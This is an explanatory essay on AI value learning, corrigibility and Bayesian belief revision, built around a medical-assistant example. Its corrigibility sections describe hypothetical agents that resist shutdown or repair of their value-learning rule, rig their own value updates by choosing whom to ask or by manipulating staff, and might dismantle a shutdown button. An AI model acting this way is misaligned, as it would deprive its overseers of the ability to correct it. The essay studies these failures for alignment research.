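where the sum runs over all cases x in D and their answers y. People supply both parts. They judge how plausible Z is before seeing the data, and how probable answer y is for case x if Z is true. Each judgement concerns the text or a single case, so nobody has to read the whole of D. Networks learn to imitate these judgements, since the search needs far too many for people to make them all.

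Once the search has found the best text, people use it to answer a random sample of the new cases, and a network learns to imitate those answers for the rest. The network only has to handle cases like the ones it trained on, because people, guided by the text, generalise from the old cases to the new ones. Researchers call a simplified version of this scheme imitative generalisation.

Suppose D contains patient records, including whether patients were glad of their treatment a year later. One text says that patients with family nearby regret treatment because they prefer to be at home. Another says that patients treated in the east wing come to regret it. At this hospital, most patients with family nearby happened to be in the east wing, so both texts fit the records.

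| Text | Prior | Log of the prior | Fit to the records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family nearby | 0.2 | −1.6 | −40 | −41.6 |
| East wing | 0.001 | −6.9 | −38 | −44.9 |

The east-wing text fits slightly better, but people find it so implausible that the family text scores higher overall. An ordinary network might have learned either rule, and the east-wing rule would be useless at another hospital. Enough evidence can still outweigh the human prior. If the east-wing text kept its advantage of 2 on every batch of records this size, it would score higher overall after three batches.

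The prior could separate texts about a person's values that evidence can't separate. A text may include claims about which of Omar's choices were mistakes, so "Omar wants a long life and acts sensibly" and "Omar wants to suffer and always fails" fit his behaviour equally well. The sum is therefore the same for both, and only Prior(Z) separates them. If people give the second text a millionth of the probability of the first, it stays a millionth as probable as the first however much Omar does.

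The method may be hard to carry out because searching over long texts is difficult, and a text containing everything a large network has learned might be too long to use. *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats the proposal as an instructive idea rather than a complete plan. In the discussion under the post, Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different worry about the last step. A network trained on N answers and then used for 10N more could give a catastrophic answer with probability 1 in 10N each time. It would then have about a 90% chance of giving none in training and a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average quality and needs something else to deal with rare failures.

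### Judgements that people would not endorse

Demski objected to learning the prior from humans because people don't fully endorse their own reactions. *Learning Normativity* takes the target to be correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should", and describes norms as the outcome of a complex negotiation between people. The prior someone gives when asked may differ from the one they should give, even by their own standards. For example, a panel of healthy people might find it very plausible that anyone who refuses treatment is confused, then change their minds after a week on a cancer ward.

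To address a related problem, Christiano proposes giving people help from AI systems. These systems could break a hard question into smaller ones for a person to answer, or argue opposite sides while the person judges. With such help, the panel might hear from patients, notice that its members contradict one another, and arrive at a prior that they would stand by for longer.

This improves the prior but doesn't make it correct by definition. Somebody has to choose the kind of help, and help that is good at changing people's minds may not improve their thinking. Any approval the panel gives its new prior is also a human judgement, which the panel might later withdraw. Demski would therefore also let people give feedback on how the system reasons.

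The objection matters more for some assumptions than for others. Any sensible panel would reject the anti-optimiser, even with imperfect judgement and no help. But thoughtful people disagree about whether Omar's impatience is a mistake or he really cares less about next year, and their answers could change with the wording of the question. A prior taken from people is most reliable for rejecting the large reversals that no amount of behavioural evidence can rule out, and least reliable for the distinctions between bias and value that affect everyday advice.

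### What more people can settle

Suppose the assistant has no figures for how often patients accept gruelling treatments. It watches 1,000 patients make many choices each, and finds that 620 of them accept about 20% of the time and 380 about 70% of the time. It has now corrected its guesses about how many kinds of patient there are, how common each kind is and how each behaves. It would also have noticed a third kind if there were one. But it can't tell which kind puts comfort first. Statisticians call this label switching, because swapping the names of the two groups leaves the probability of the data unchanged.

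If the designer had fixed the value prior at 0.62 for comfort, the data would have shown that the group of 620 was almost certainly the one that wants comfort. An assistant that learns the share of comfort-first patients, starting from an even spread over all shares, can't draw this conclusion, because it assigns equal probability to "62% want comfort and seldom accept" and "38% want comfort and often accept". Making the value prior learnable removed the fixed assumption that had let the assistant learn the human model. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' learner could learn the planner if it knew some of the rewards, or adjust both if it started near a trusted planner, but it failed when it had to learn both from nothing.

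Very little outside information is enough to restore the fixed point. If all patients follow the same human model, knowing one patient's priority for certain lets the assistant label both groups and so infer the priorities of the other 999. Patients' own statements can provide this information if the designer trusts them. Suppose each statement is right with probability 0.9 and the errors are independent. If the two possible labelings start out equally probable, one statement makes the labeling it supports nine times as probable as the other, and three statements that agree make it 729 times as probable.

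The result is different if the errors have a common cause. Perhaps everyone at the clinic says they want to live as long as possible because their families are listening. If there is a 10% chance that statements mislead in this way, and they are otherwise accurate, the odds are nine to one after the first statement and stay there even after the thousandth. Data from many people can correct mistakes that differ from person to person, but to correct a mistake that everyone makes, the assistant needs a different kind of evidence, such as what patients say when their families have left the room, and a reason to trust that evidence more.

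## Whether an agent would accept changes to its own top level

Suppose the clinic's staff discover that many patients say they want to live as long as possible only because their families are listening. If the assistant's model of humans allows for this, the assistant can learn it by a rule it already has. If the model treats every statement as sincere, hearing more statements won't help. The staff will have to change the rule by replacing the model, and they may need to switch the assistant off while they do so.

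Researchers call an AI that cooperates with this kind of correction corrigible. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists what Nate Soares and colleagues wanted from such an agent when they introduced the term in 2015. The agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the button press, make sure any agents it builds behave the same way, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. Agents with fixed goals tend not to be corrigible. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop people from reprogramming it to make staples, because the change would mean fewer paperclips.

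### Fully updated deference

The computer scientist Stuart Russell hopes to avoid this problem by making an AI unsure of its goal. Suppose the assistant now manages a patient's care, and the staff try to switch it off. It assigns a probability of 0.45 to the patient wanting comfort and 0.55 to the patient wanting long life, with the same utilities as before. It believes that the staff know which the patient wants, but that their care would be worth only 80% as much as the best it could provide.

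| Option | If comfort first | If long life first | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now on its best guess (more treatment) | 3 | 9 | 6.30 |
| Let the staff switch it off and take over | 8 | 7.2 | 7.56 |
| Stay on, learn what the patient wants, then act | 10 | 9 | 9.45 |

If only the first two options exist, the assistant will let the staff switch it off as long as their care is worth more than two thirds of the best it could provide itself. With many more possible goals, this threshold would be far lower, because the assistant would be much less likely to guess the right one. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues developed this idea in 2017 as the off-switch game.

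The third option spoils the result. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about it between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky's side calls it the problem of fully updated deference, and the argument goes like this:

1. The agent is unsure which utility function is right, and defers to people because they know something about it that the agent doesn't.
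2. The agent can learn what they know by watching and questioning them, and it can do this best if it stays on.
3. Eventually it expects no further evidence worth the cost of collecting. It then averages over whatever uncertainty is left.
4. An agent that maximises a fixed average of utility functions acts exactly like an agent with a single utility function, so it has no more reason to defer than the paperclip maker.
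5. The agent can foresee all this, which gives it a reason to avoid being switched off now.

The third step doesn't require certainty. The LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* explains that an agent's caution depends on how much it expects future observations to change its beliefs. When the assistant's probability for comfort is 0.45, it expects to gain 0.066 bits of information from the patient's next choice. When that probability has fallen to 0.005, it expects only 0.0013 bits. The expected gain can also be zero while the agent is still very unsure. An assistant that gave equal probability to the usual human model and its reverse stayed at 0.62 for comfort after thousands of choices. It valued care at home at 6.96 and more treatment at 5.28, and it would act the same way as an assistant whose designer had written in those two numbers as its goal.

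Russell's objection applies to the second and fifth steps, which hold only if the agent can stay on and observe without doing harm. Otherwise, it can't be sure that people would want it to stay on. In the table, the assistant should let the staff switch it off if staying on would make the patient worse off by more than 1.89. The objection is strong for an assistant that is using up a scarce drug or standing in someone's way, but much weaker for one that could stay on just to read the clinic's records.

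The table also leaves out what the staff would do after switching the assistant off. They would probably repair it and turn it back on, so the patient might get care worth nearly 9.45. That would remove most of the assistant's reason to resist, as long as it agreed that the repair was an improvement.

### The same problem one level up

An agent may well not agree to a change to its own top level. Suppose the designer accidentally gave the assistant a human model with the two acceptance rates swapped. The staff notice and want to install the correct model.

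The assistant calculates that this repair would do great harm. With its present model, it expects to find out what the patient wants and provide it, for an expected utility of 0.62 × 10 + 0.38 × 9 = 9.62. With the staff's model, it expects to draw the opposite conclusion every time, giving more treatment to a patient who wants comfort and home care to one who wants a long life, for an expected utility of 0.62 × 3 + 0.38 × 2 = 2.62. So before it has met the patient, it expects the repair to lower utility by 7. After thousands of choices, it will be almost sure that this patient wants comfort, and will still expect a loss of 7. The patient in fact wants a long life and would gain 7 from the repair.

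The assistant remains uncertain about the patient's values, but this makes no difference because its uncertainty doesn't extend to the rule the staff want to change, which connects the patient's choices to those values. So by default, an agent has the same reason to resist a change to its rule for learning values as the paperclip maker does to resist a change to its goal. Yudkowsky concludes that "structural metaness doesn't yield progress on shutdownability".

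The designer could add a level, so that the assistant is also unsure which human model is right. Suppose it gives the correct model a probability of 0.1 and the reversed one 0.9, and believes that the staff would complain about the reversed model with probability 0.9 if that model was wrong and 0.05 if it was right. When they complain, the odds for the correct model rise from 1:9 to 2:1. The extra level lets the assistant treat the complaint as evidence and change its own mind, without anyone having to modify it directly.

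This is an improvement, but it depends on the figures 0.9 and 0.05, which now belong to the top level. If the designer had believed that staff complain about human models 90% of the time whether or not they are right, their complaint would have left the odds at 1:9. The staff would then have to change that belief, and the assistant would expect the change to make it gullible. Another level could let the assistant treat this correction as evidence too, but the same problem would arise at the new top level. Any finite hierarchy of priors is equivalent to a single prior, so an agent with such a hierarchy will also end up with one averaged utility function for any given evidence.

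### Getting the right answer in the limit

Russell replied that Yudkowsky's example assumes an AI that is completely certain of something completely false, which could happen only if its prior excluded the truth. If the prior includes people's real values and those values can be identified from the evidence, a fully updated agent will want what people want. It might still refuse to be switched off, but by then nobody would have a good reason to switch it off. One participant in the LessWrong discussion called such a system "aligned but not corrigible". Russell added that a small error needn't matter. If the AI settles on a utility function that gives people 99.9% of what the right one would have given them, they will probably still be far better off than without its help.

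On this view, fully updated deference shows only that the learning procedure must reach the right answer, or come close to it, as evidence grows without limit, so it isn't a separate problem. Russell also rejected the complaint that learning values merely moves the difficulty up a level. He compared learning values to writing down a method for finding square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning values would be much simpler than a full description of them, but doubted that anyone knows such a rule.

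Paul Christiano has explained why Russell's reply doesn't reassure many researchers. They expect the prior to be wrong, or human behaviour to leave people's values undetermined, and they were interested in corrigibility because it might let them avoid solving those problems. The argument shows that uncertainty about utility functions can't let them avoid the problems, but it doesn't make the problems any worse. As Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, inferring people's goals from their decisions gives no guidance on how to separate the good part of those decisions from the bad. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed and habitual Omars are extreme versions of the same difficulty, and neither disappears in the limit.

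Christiano also describes two reasons for hope. The limit may be far off, so AI systems will have plenty to learn from people for a long time. Or cognitive science may keep up with AI, so that the best available human model is always good enough for the systems of the day. Both depend on timing, and neither helps once an agent has learned all it can from a bad model.

### What determined objection should tell an agent

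Some defenders of value learning think that a good reasoner would always be willing to listen. Suppose the assistant is almost sure that it understands its patients, but the staff, who are frightened and don't seem confused, still try to switch it off after hearing its explanation. If the assistant had given this a probability of one in a billion, it has received about 30 bits of surprising evidence, and it should suspect that the right hypothesis is missing from its list. Physicists had confirmed Newton's laws for two centuries, but they did not dismiss the observations that didn't fit as a coincidence.

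A sensible person would react that way, but Bayes' rule alone can't add to the list. The designer would have to supply a procedure for adding to it, and that procedure could also be wrong.

The objection must also come as a surprise. Suppose the assistant's human model includes the belief that medical staff care too much about keeping people alive. It might then assign a probability of, say, 0.95 to their objecting to home care. Their objection would carry only 0.07 bits of surprise, and the assistant would attribute it to the bias it had already assumed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the general point that deference depends on both calibrated uncertainty about the goal and a model in which people's interventions are reasonably rational signals of that goal. Deference weakens if either condition does. An agent with a badly mistaken human model most needs correcting, but it is likely to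 fail the second condition.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a LessWrong post, traces this difficulty back to Yudkowsky's original idea of building an agent that somehow understands it may be flawed. The agent must keep that understanding as it learns, even though it has to become confident about many other things. It is easy to write a toy prior that never updates on a particular abstract belief, but building one into a realistic general-purpose reasoner would be an impressive achievement.

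The post also disputes a more hopeful idea of Christiano's. An agent that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer would like it to know them better, so it should help people improve it. If so, a designer needs only to get the agent roughly right, and repeated correction will fix the remaining errors. The post compares this to testing a cargo ship on a lake. The builder can fix every leak found there and still know little about how the ship will do in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Similarly, developers can correct the faults they see in an AI, but some faults will appear only after it has learned much more and redesigned parts of itself, and by then it may no longer want their help. The post's conclusion that failure is almost certain rests on its own rough estimates of how many hidden faults could survive testing.

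### Agents that steer their own lessons

An agent that welcomes changes to its values can be dangerous too, because it may try to influence what those changes are. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection and illustrates it with an agent that gives equal probability to two moral views, that baking cakes is good and that killing people is good. The agent can bake one cake or kill three people. It can also ask its programmers which view is right, and it already knows they will say "cake".

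If the agent asks, it will value only cakes, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values will stay evenly split, and three deaths will score half of 3, or 1.5. So it avoids asking and kills three people. This happens because its values change only when it hears the answer, even though it already knows what the answer will be. Armstrong proposes a rule to prevent this, which he calls the "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each utility function later must equal the probability it gives now. A Bayesian's beliefs about ordinary facts always obey a similar rule, but beliefs about values may not if they depend on what someone will say and the agent can affect what that person says.

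Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, developed this into a general theory. Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after each history. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the average reward function

Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

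is the same for every policy π that the agent could follow. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can push its expected values in a direction it prefers.

A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. This means that there is a fixed rule η, which says how probable each reward function is in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h)

The right values are then a fact about the environment. The agent's history is only evidence of that fact and can't change it.

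Armstrong and colleagues' example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the first parent they ask recommends. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy, with a reward of 10 against 1 for the doctor's. Whether the child can rig this process depends on what the parents would say:

- If the parents are sure to agree, and are equally likely to say either, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
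- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because asking either gives a 50% chance of each goal. But it isn't uninfluenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right goal depends on whom the child asks.
- If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a goal by picking a parent.

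Armstrong and colleagues then trained agents on a small grid, with the father one square away, the mother two squares away in the other direction, and money and a stethoscope close by. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. An agent that asked nobody stayed evenly split between the goals. They counted the mother's answer as correct and compared each agent with one that pursued the goal she would have named.

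| What the parents would say | What the agent learned to do | Reward by its own reckoning | True reward | True reward of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walk to the mother to hear "banker", then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
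| The same answer, either equally likely | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what its mother will say but has to hear it for the answer to count. Going straight to the money would have been better under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes this kind of sacrifice, where it does worse under every reward function it might learn. They also prove that for any riggable process, the agent will make such a sacrifice under some relabelling of the reward functions.

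Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the goal. Whether or not it does, it has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal and tries to lose. Armstrong's 2015 paper has a stricter version of the conservation rule that excludes this case by requiring the rule to hold even when we assume a particular fact, such as that the coin lands heads.

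### Openness to correction against resistance to manipulation

To make learning uninfluenceable, the designer has to fix in advance both a prior over environments and the rule η, which specifies which facts about an environment determine the right values. For the medical assistant, η includes the human model. If the staff can change η while the assistant is running, its final values depend on what the staff do, which it can influence by choosing what to show them. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable", and that designers who want an uninfluenceable one therefore have to settle a great deal beforehand.

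So a designer seems to have to choose between an assistant that has a reason to manipulate the people who can change its top level and one whose protected top level will keep any mistake in it. Armstrong and colleagues ask whether some compromise might be almost unriggable. That standard seems hard to meet in their example, where an agent gains 9δ in reward if it can raise the chance of the banker's goal by δ. If manipulating a parent reduces its reward by 0.1, the agent will refrain only when δ is below about 0.011.

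They also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write on a piece of paper in an hour. The agent can write its own function on the paper. If we instead tell it to maximise the function that the person would have written if we had never turned the agent on, writing its own would not help. The staff could similarly tell the assistant to use whatever human model they would have chosen in its absence. But people often find a system's mistakes by watching it work, and the staff would not have seen the assistant's mistakes if they had never turned it on. The method therefore ignores many of the corrections that they would most want to make.

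Armstrong's other approach, indifference, shows that the choice is less stark. An agent manipulates its teachers because it scores its actions by the values it will end up with. A designer can change that score. When the agent's utility function changes from u to v, its overall score becomes

v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change)

plus any constants from earlier changes. The second term removes what the agent expects to achieve under its new values, and the third gives it what it would have expected to achieve under the old ones. Suppose the assistant expects 100 if it goes on pursuing comfort and 30 if the staff switch it to long life. After the switch, its score is v − 30 + 100, which it expects to equal 100. It therefore gains nothing by preventing the switch or by bringing it about. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues u wholeheartedly until the change and v afterwards.

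This agent is open to correction and has no incentive to steer it, so the conflict is avoidable. But its indifference causes two problems. The agent doesn't care whether people remain able to correct it, and might dismantle the shutdown button if it needed the parts. It also doesn't care about anything it will value only later. If the staff were going to switch the assistant to valuing long life tomorrow, it would throw away all of the clinic's life-prolonging drug today to make one patient slightly more comfortable.

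The agent in *Proper value learning through indifference* also has a fixed top level. In the discussion under the post, one commenter worried that the agent would let a saboteur change its values as readily as it would let its programmers. Armstrong answered that it accepts only the kinds of change its designer specified, such as certain conversations with certain people, and resists all others. The agent therefore accepts changes to its current utility function but resists changes to the formula around it. If the designer specified the wrong conversations, the staff again face an agent that resists correction.

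Other proposals put deference outside the learned values. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), gives an agent five utility functions in strict order of priority. Deference to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and finally the ordinary task. Nayebi proves that this makes the agent corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where it sees only part of the situation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues that shutdown commands need strict priority over every other task, but it holds that an AI will defer only if it is uncertain. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an agent with no preference between being switched off sooner or later. Such an agent wouldn't need to be uncertain about its goal. *Corrigibility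 Transformation* offers a method for turning any goal into one that accepts updates, whereas the off-switch game works only if the AI is already trying to serve a person's utility function.

At the top level, these designs replace the question "what do people value, and how do their choices reveal it?" with "what counts as a correction, and from whom?" The second question is probably much easier, but researchers don't fully agree on the answer. Thornley wants an agent that neither prevents people from pressing its shutdown button nor causes them to press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement not to cause shutdown, because an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down. An assistant built to Thornley's specification would not try to get the staff to switch it off, even if it had just worked out that its model of humans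 was reversed.

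## Revising a prior when a new hypothesis appears

Staff who correct an assistant may have to give it a hypothesis that its prior left out. Bayes' rule can't add one, and a learner that lacks the right hypothesis can behave strangely. In the essay *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski describes a learner that watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3. The learner starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/2.

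Every head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and every tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the learner favours a false hypothesis by odds of around 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ to one. The difference between heads and tails keeps returning to zero and changing sign however long the tossing goes on, so the learner will eventually become just as sure of the opposite bias.

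It also predicts badly. When it is sure of one bias or the other, its average penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each outcome) is 1.085 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for a learner that always gives heads a probability of 1/2. Demski points out that the learner would do better if it abandoned Bayes' rule and kept its two hypotheses at even odds, because it would then always give heads a probability of 1/2.

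A hyperprior over the same two hypotheses doesn't help. It averages out to a single pair of starting probabilities, and starting at nine to one instead of even odds makes about as much difference as three extra heads. Adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair solves the problem. Even if it starts at a probability of one in a million, it typically becomes more probable than either of the others within about 400 tosses. After 10,000 tosses with 5,050 heads, the data are about 10²⁴⁰ times as probable under it as under its nearest rival.

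The medical assistant can have the same problem. Suppose a patient puts independence first and accepts about 45% of gruelling treatments. Each acceptance halves the assistant's odds for comfort over long life, and each refusal multiplies them by 1.75, so the effects nearly cancel on average. After 50 choices, the assistant will typically favour either comfort or long life by around 80 to 1, with the direction determined largely by luck.

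### Leaving room for something else

A new hypothesis needs some probability, but the probabilities of the existing hypotheses already add up to one. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested including a catch-all from the start, the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, explain that Shimony did not want to assign the catch-all a numerical probability. The philosopher John Earman later described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, and worried that successive theories would get smaller and smaller shares, until a new one started with almost no probability.

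The catch-all also has no likelihood, because nobody can say how probable it is that a patient will accept a gruelling treatment if they value something that nobody has thought of. Without that likelihood, the assistant can't calculate the total probability of the evidence, which it needs to give any hypothesis an absolute probability. It can still calculate the ratio between the probabilities of two listed hypotheses, because the total cancels.

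Wenmackers and Romeijn build their "open-minded Bayesianism" on these ratios. In their example, a food inspector tests dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish is infected with probability 1% if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five dishes she tests are positive. Five positives have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen is careful and 0.00032 if it is careless, so if she started with even odds, she should now consider a careless kitchen about three million times as probable as a careful one. Then she wonders whether her test strips were contaminated, which would have made every result positive.

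She gives the new hypothesis the prior it should have had at the start, scales down the other two priors by the same factor, and applies the old evidence to all three. If the three priors are equal, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Her probability for carelessness falls from almost 1 to about 0.0003, although she hasn't tested another dish. Carelessness is still three million times as probable as care, because the procedure doesn't change the ratio between the old hypotheses' probabilities. Until another new hypothesis appears, she reasons like an ordinary Bayesian, but treats all her probabilities as conditional on the truth being in her current list.

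### Whether the old ratios should survive

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) derives a similar rule from a theory of choice. When new possibilities are added, the probabilities of the old ones are scaled down in proportion, which reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, where eliminating some possibilities scales up the probabilities of the rest.

Karni and Vierø construct the possible states of the world from a person's options and their possible results. Suppose a doctor can offer home care or more treatment, and the patient may end up glad or sorry. Each state specifies the result of both options, so there are four states. If the doctor discovers a third possible result, there are nine. If the doctor discovers a third option instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two. In either case, the relative probabilities of the old events stay the same, and so do the person's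 preferences among gambles with known odds. The rule does not determine the probability of the new possibilities. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory likewise does not determine the prior.

Keeping the old ratios can be a mistake, because thinking of a new hypothesis may change how probable the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose the designer gives "independence first" a probability of 0.2, then realises that the patients who seemed to care most about comfort were often trying to avoid depending on their children.

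| | Comfort | Long life | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.62 | 0.38 | not listed |
| Taken from both in proportion | 0.496 | 0.304 | 0.2 |
| Taken from comfort alone | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.2 |

Reverse Bayesianism seems to require the second row, but the third is more sensible here. The philosopher Anna Mahtani published counterexamples to the rule in 2021. *Awareness revision and belief extension* answers them by dividing the change into two stages. The agent first works out how its old hypotheses correspond to the new ones, then extends its probabilities. If the old "comfort first" covered everyone who now counts as putting comfort or independence first, the agent should keep the ratio of that combined group to the long-life group at 0.62 to 0.38, which gives the third row. This keeps the rule, but someone has to judge what the old hypothesis meant.

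Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, asks why someone should trust the old probability ratios when the list of hypotheses behind them has turned out to be incomplete. Schipper proposes an agent that has several priors, gives each a probability, and acts on the most probable one. When the agent becomes aware of something new, it extends every prior by reverse Bayesianism, sometimes in more than one way, and acts on the most probable extension.

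Suppose the medical assistant gives prior A (0.9 for comfort) a probability of 0.6 and prior B (0.2 for comfort) a probability of 0.4, and acts only on the more probable one, A. Then the staff mention that families may be putting pressure on patients, a possibility the assistant had never considered. Prior A has two plausible extensions, one with frequent pressure and one with rare pressure, and each gets 0.3. Prior B has only one, which gets 0.4. Because B's extension is now the most probable, the assistant switches to B, and its probability for comfort drops from 0.9 to 0.2.

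Schipper's rule preserves the old ratios within each prior and the total probability of each prior's extensions, but it lets the agent drop the prior it was using. Schipper thinks this may suit ideas that transform a person's outlook. In the clinic example, though, the assistant has learned nothing about comfort, and it switched priors only because A's support was divided between two extensions. An assistant that averaged the priors would have stayed at 0.62.

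### A stream of bad suggestions

If an ordinary Bayesian's initial hypotheses include the true one, its predictions will almost certainly converge on the true probabilities. A learner that accepts new hypotheses can lose this guarantee. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that the learners described by Wenmackers and Romeijn can fail to converge even after the true hypothesis is added.

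The danger comes from hypotheses that people devise after seeing the data. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the learner is already considering that hypothesis. After ten tosses with nine heads, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly this sequence and will land tails next. The new hypothesis gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, while the true one gives it 0.039. If the new hypothesis gets a prior of only 0.005 and the true one gets the rest, the new one's posterior probability is 0.11. After twenty tosses with eighteen heads, a similar hypothesis with the same prior would reach 0.77. The next toss will probably refute each of these hypotheses, but if people keep proposing new ones, they can distort the learner's predictions forever.

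Sterkenburg and de Heide admit that scientists would be unlikely to go on adding hypotheses mindlessly once they had the true one, but scientists don't know when they have it. In their solution, all future hypotheses must share a limited reserve of prior probability, and the learner treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the learner itself did. A new hypothesis therefore gets no credit for fitting data that its inventor had already seen, and only later observations can raise its probability. Under these rules, the learner's predictions of the next outcome almost certainly converge on the true probabilities once the true hypothesis is among those it considers.

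To keep this guarantee, the food inspector can't count her five positive results as evidence for contaminated strips, so she has to order more dishes or open a new packet of strips. That is easy in a restaurant. But a medical assistant may have seen most of a patient's important decisions by the time anyone thinks of the right hypothesis, which would leave few to test it on.

### Checking the model from outside

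These rules don't cover when a learner should look for a new hypothesis. In a 2013 paper on the philosophy of Bayesian statistics, Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued that statisticians decide this with a check outside the model. They fit the model by Bayes' rule, use it to simulate new data, and compare the simulations with the real data. If the two look very different, they reject the model and build another, even if the first had a posterior probability of 1 among the models they considered.

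This works well for the coin. A learner that is sure the probability of heads is 2/3 should expect about 6,667 heads in 10,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of 47. It has seen 5,050, which is 34 standard deviations too few. Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this failure, because it only compares the hypotheses with one another.

The person who checks a model has to decide what to compare. If the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, the hypothesis that it is fair would pass a check on the share of heads. It would fail only if someone counted how often the same side came up twice in a row. A designer could program an assistant to run a set of checks by itself, but the choice of checks and the threshold for rejecting a model would then be fixed parts of the assistant.

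Checking also can't detect a mistake about values that doesn't change the model's predictions. The two opposite human models described earlier would both pass, because data simulated from either would look like the patient's real choices.

### Changing beliefs without new evidence

Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence was part of a broader view he called radical probabilism. Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* contrasts it with the view that every rational change of belief is an update on something the agent has observed. Jeffrey required an agent's probabilities to be consistent at any one time, but allowed them to change in almost any way over time. The usual argument for Bayes' rule, that a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for an agent who departs from it, assumes that the bookmaker knows in advance how the agent will update.

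Demski finds this freedom most useful for agents that can improve their beliefs by thinking for longer. An agent's present probability for a claim must still equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, and its beliefs must eventually settle. In some versions the agent must also become calibrated, so that things it considers 80% probable happen about 80% of the time.

A reasoner of this kind can escape the coin problem without thinking of a fair coin. It might notice that its confidence keeps collapsing, or that heads come up half the time when it has predicted two thirds, and reset its two hypotheses to even odds.

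Radical probabilism has two gaps as a design for an AI. Jeffrey gave no general rule for generating the changes, so a designer would have to supply one. Logical induction is one candidate. And although nearly every change is permissible, a probability of zero still can't become positive, so an AI that gives "independence first" zero probability can never come to believe it, just like the original assistant.

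Permitting almost any change in beliefs doesn't mean trusting every change. In Demski's account, a radical probabilist trusts the results of further thought but would refuse a pill that scrambled its beliefs. An assistant would therefore need some way to distinguish its own improved reasoning from tampering, and Demski says that people haven't clearly specified this distinction even for themselves.

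### Redescribing a change as conditioning

Demski compares Jeffrey's reasoner to a roommate who updates perfectly by Bayes' rule on evidence that we can't see, so the roommate's beliefs seem to us to shift for no reason. If every non-Bayesian change could be a Bayesian update on hidden evidence, a sceptic could say that Jeffrey's reasoner has had a fixed prior all along.

Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell answered this question in 1982 with a theorem that philosophers call superconditioning. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, states it for old probabilities P and new probabilities P′ over the same finite or countable set of possibilities ω. Someone can add further events to the agent's space so that P′ results from conditioning on one of them if and only if there is a number B for which

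P′(ω) ≤ B · P(ω) for every ω

If the set is finite, this boundedness condition requires only that nothing rises from zero to a positive probability.

Suppose the assistant's probability that a patient puts comfort first goes from 0.62 to 0.5 for no apparent reason. We can invent an event E that is certain to happen if the patient puts long life first and has probability 0.613 if they put comfort first. The total probability of E is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.613 = 0.76, and conditioning on E gives comfort a probability of 0.38 ÷ 0.76 = 0.5. So the shift is what a Bayesian would do after learning E, even if nobody can say what E is.

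| Change | Smallest B that works | Highest possible probability of the hidden event |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort goes from 0.62 to 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| The coin learner goes from odds of 2¹⁰⁰ back to even | about 2⁹⁹ | about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹ |
| "Fair" goes from 0 to 0.01 | none | no such event |

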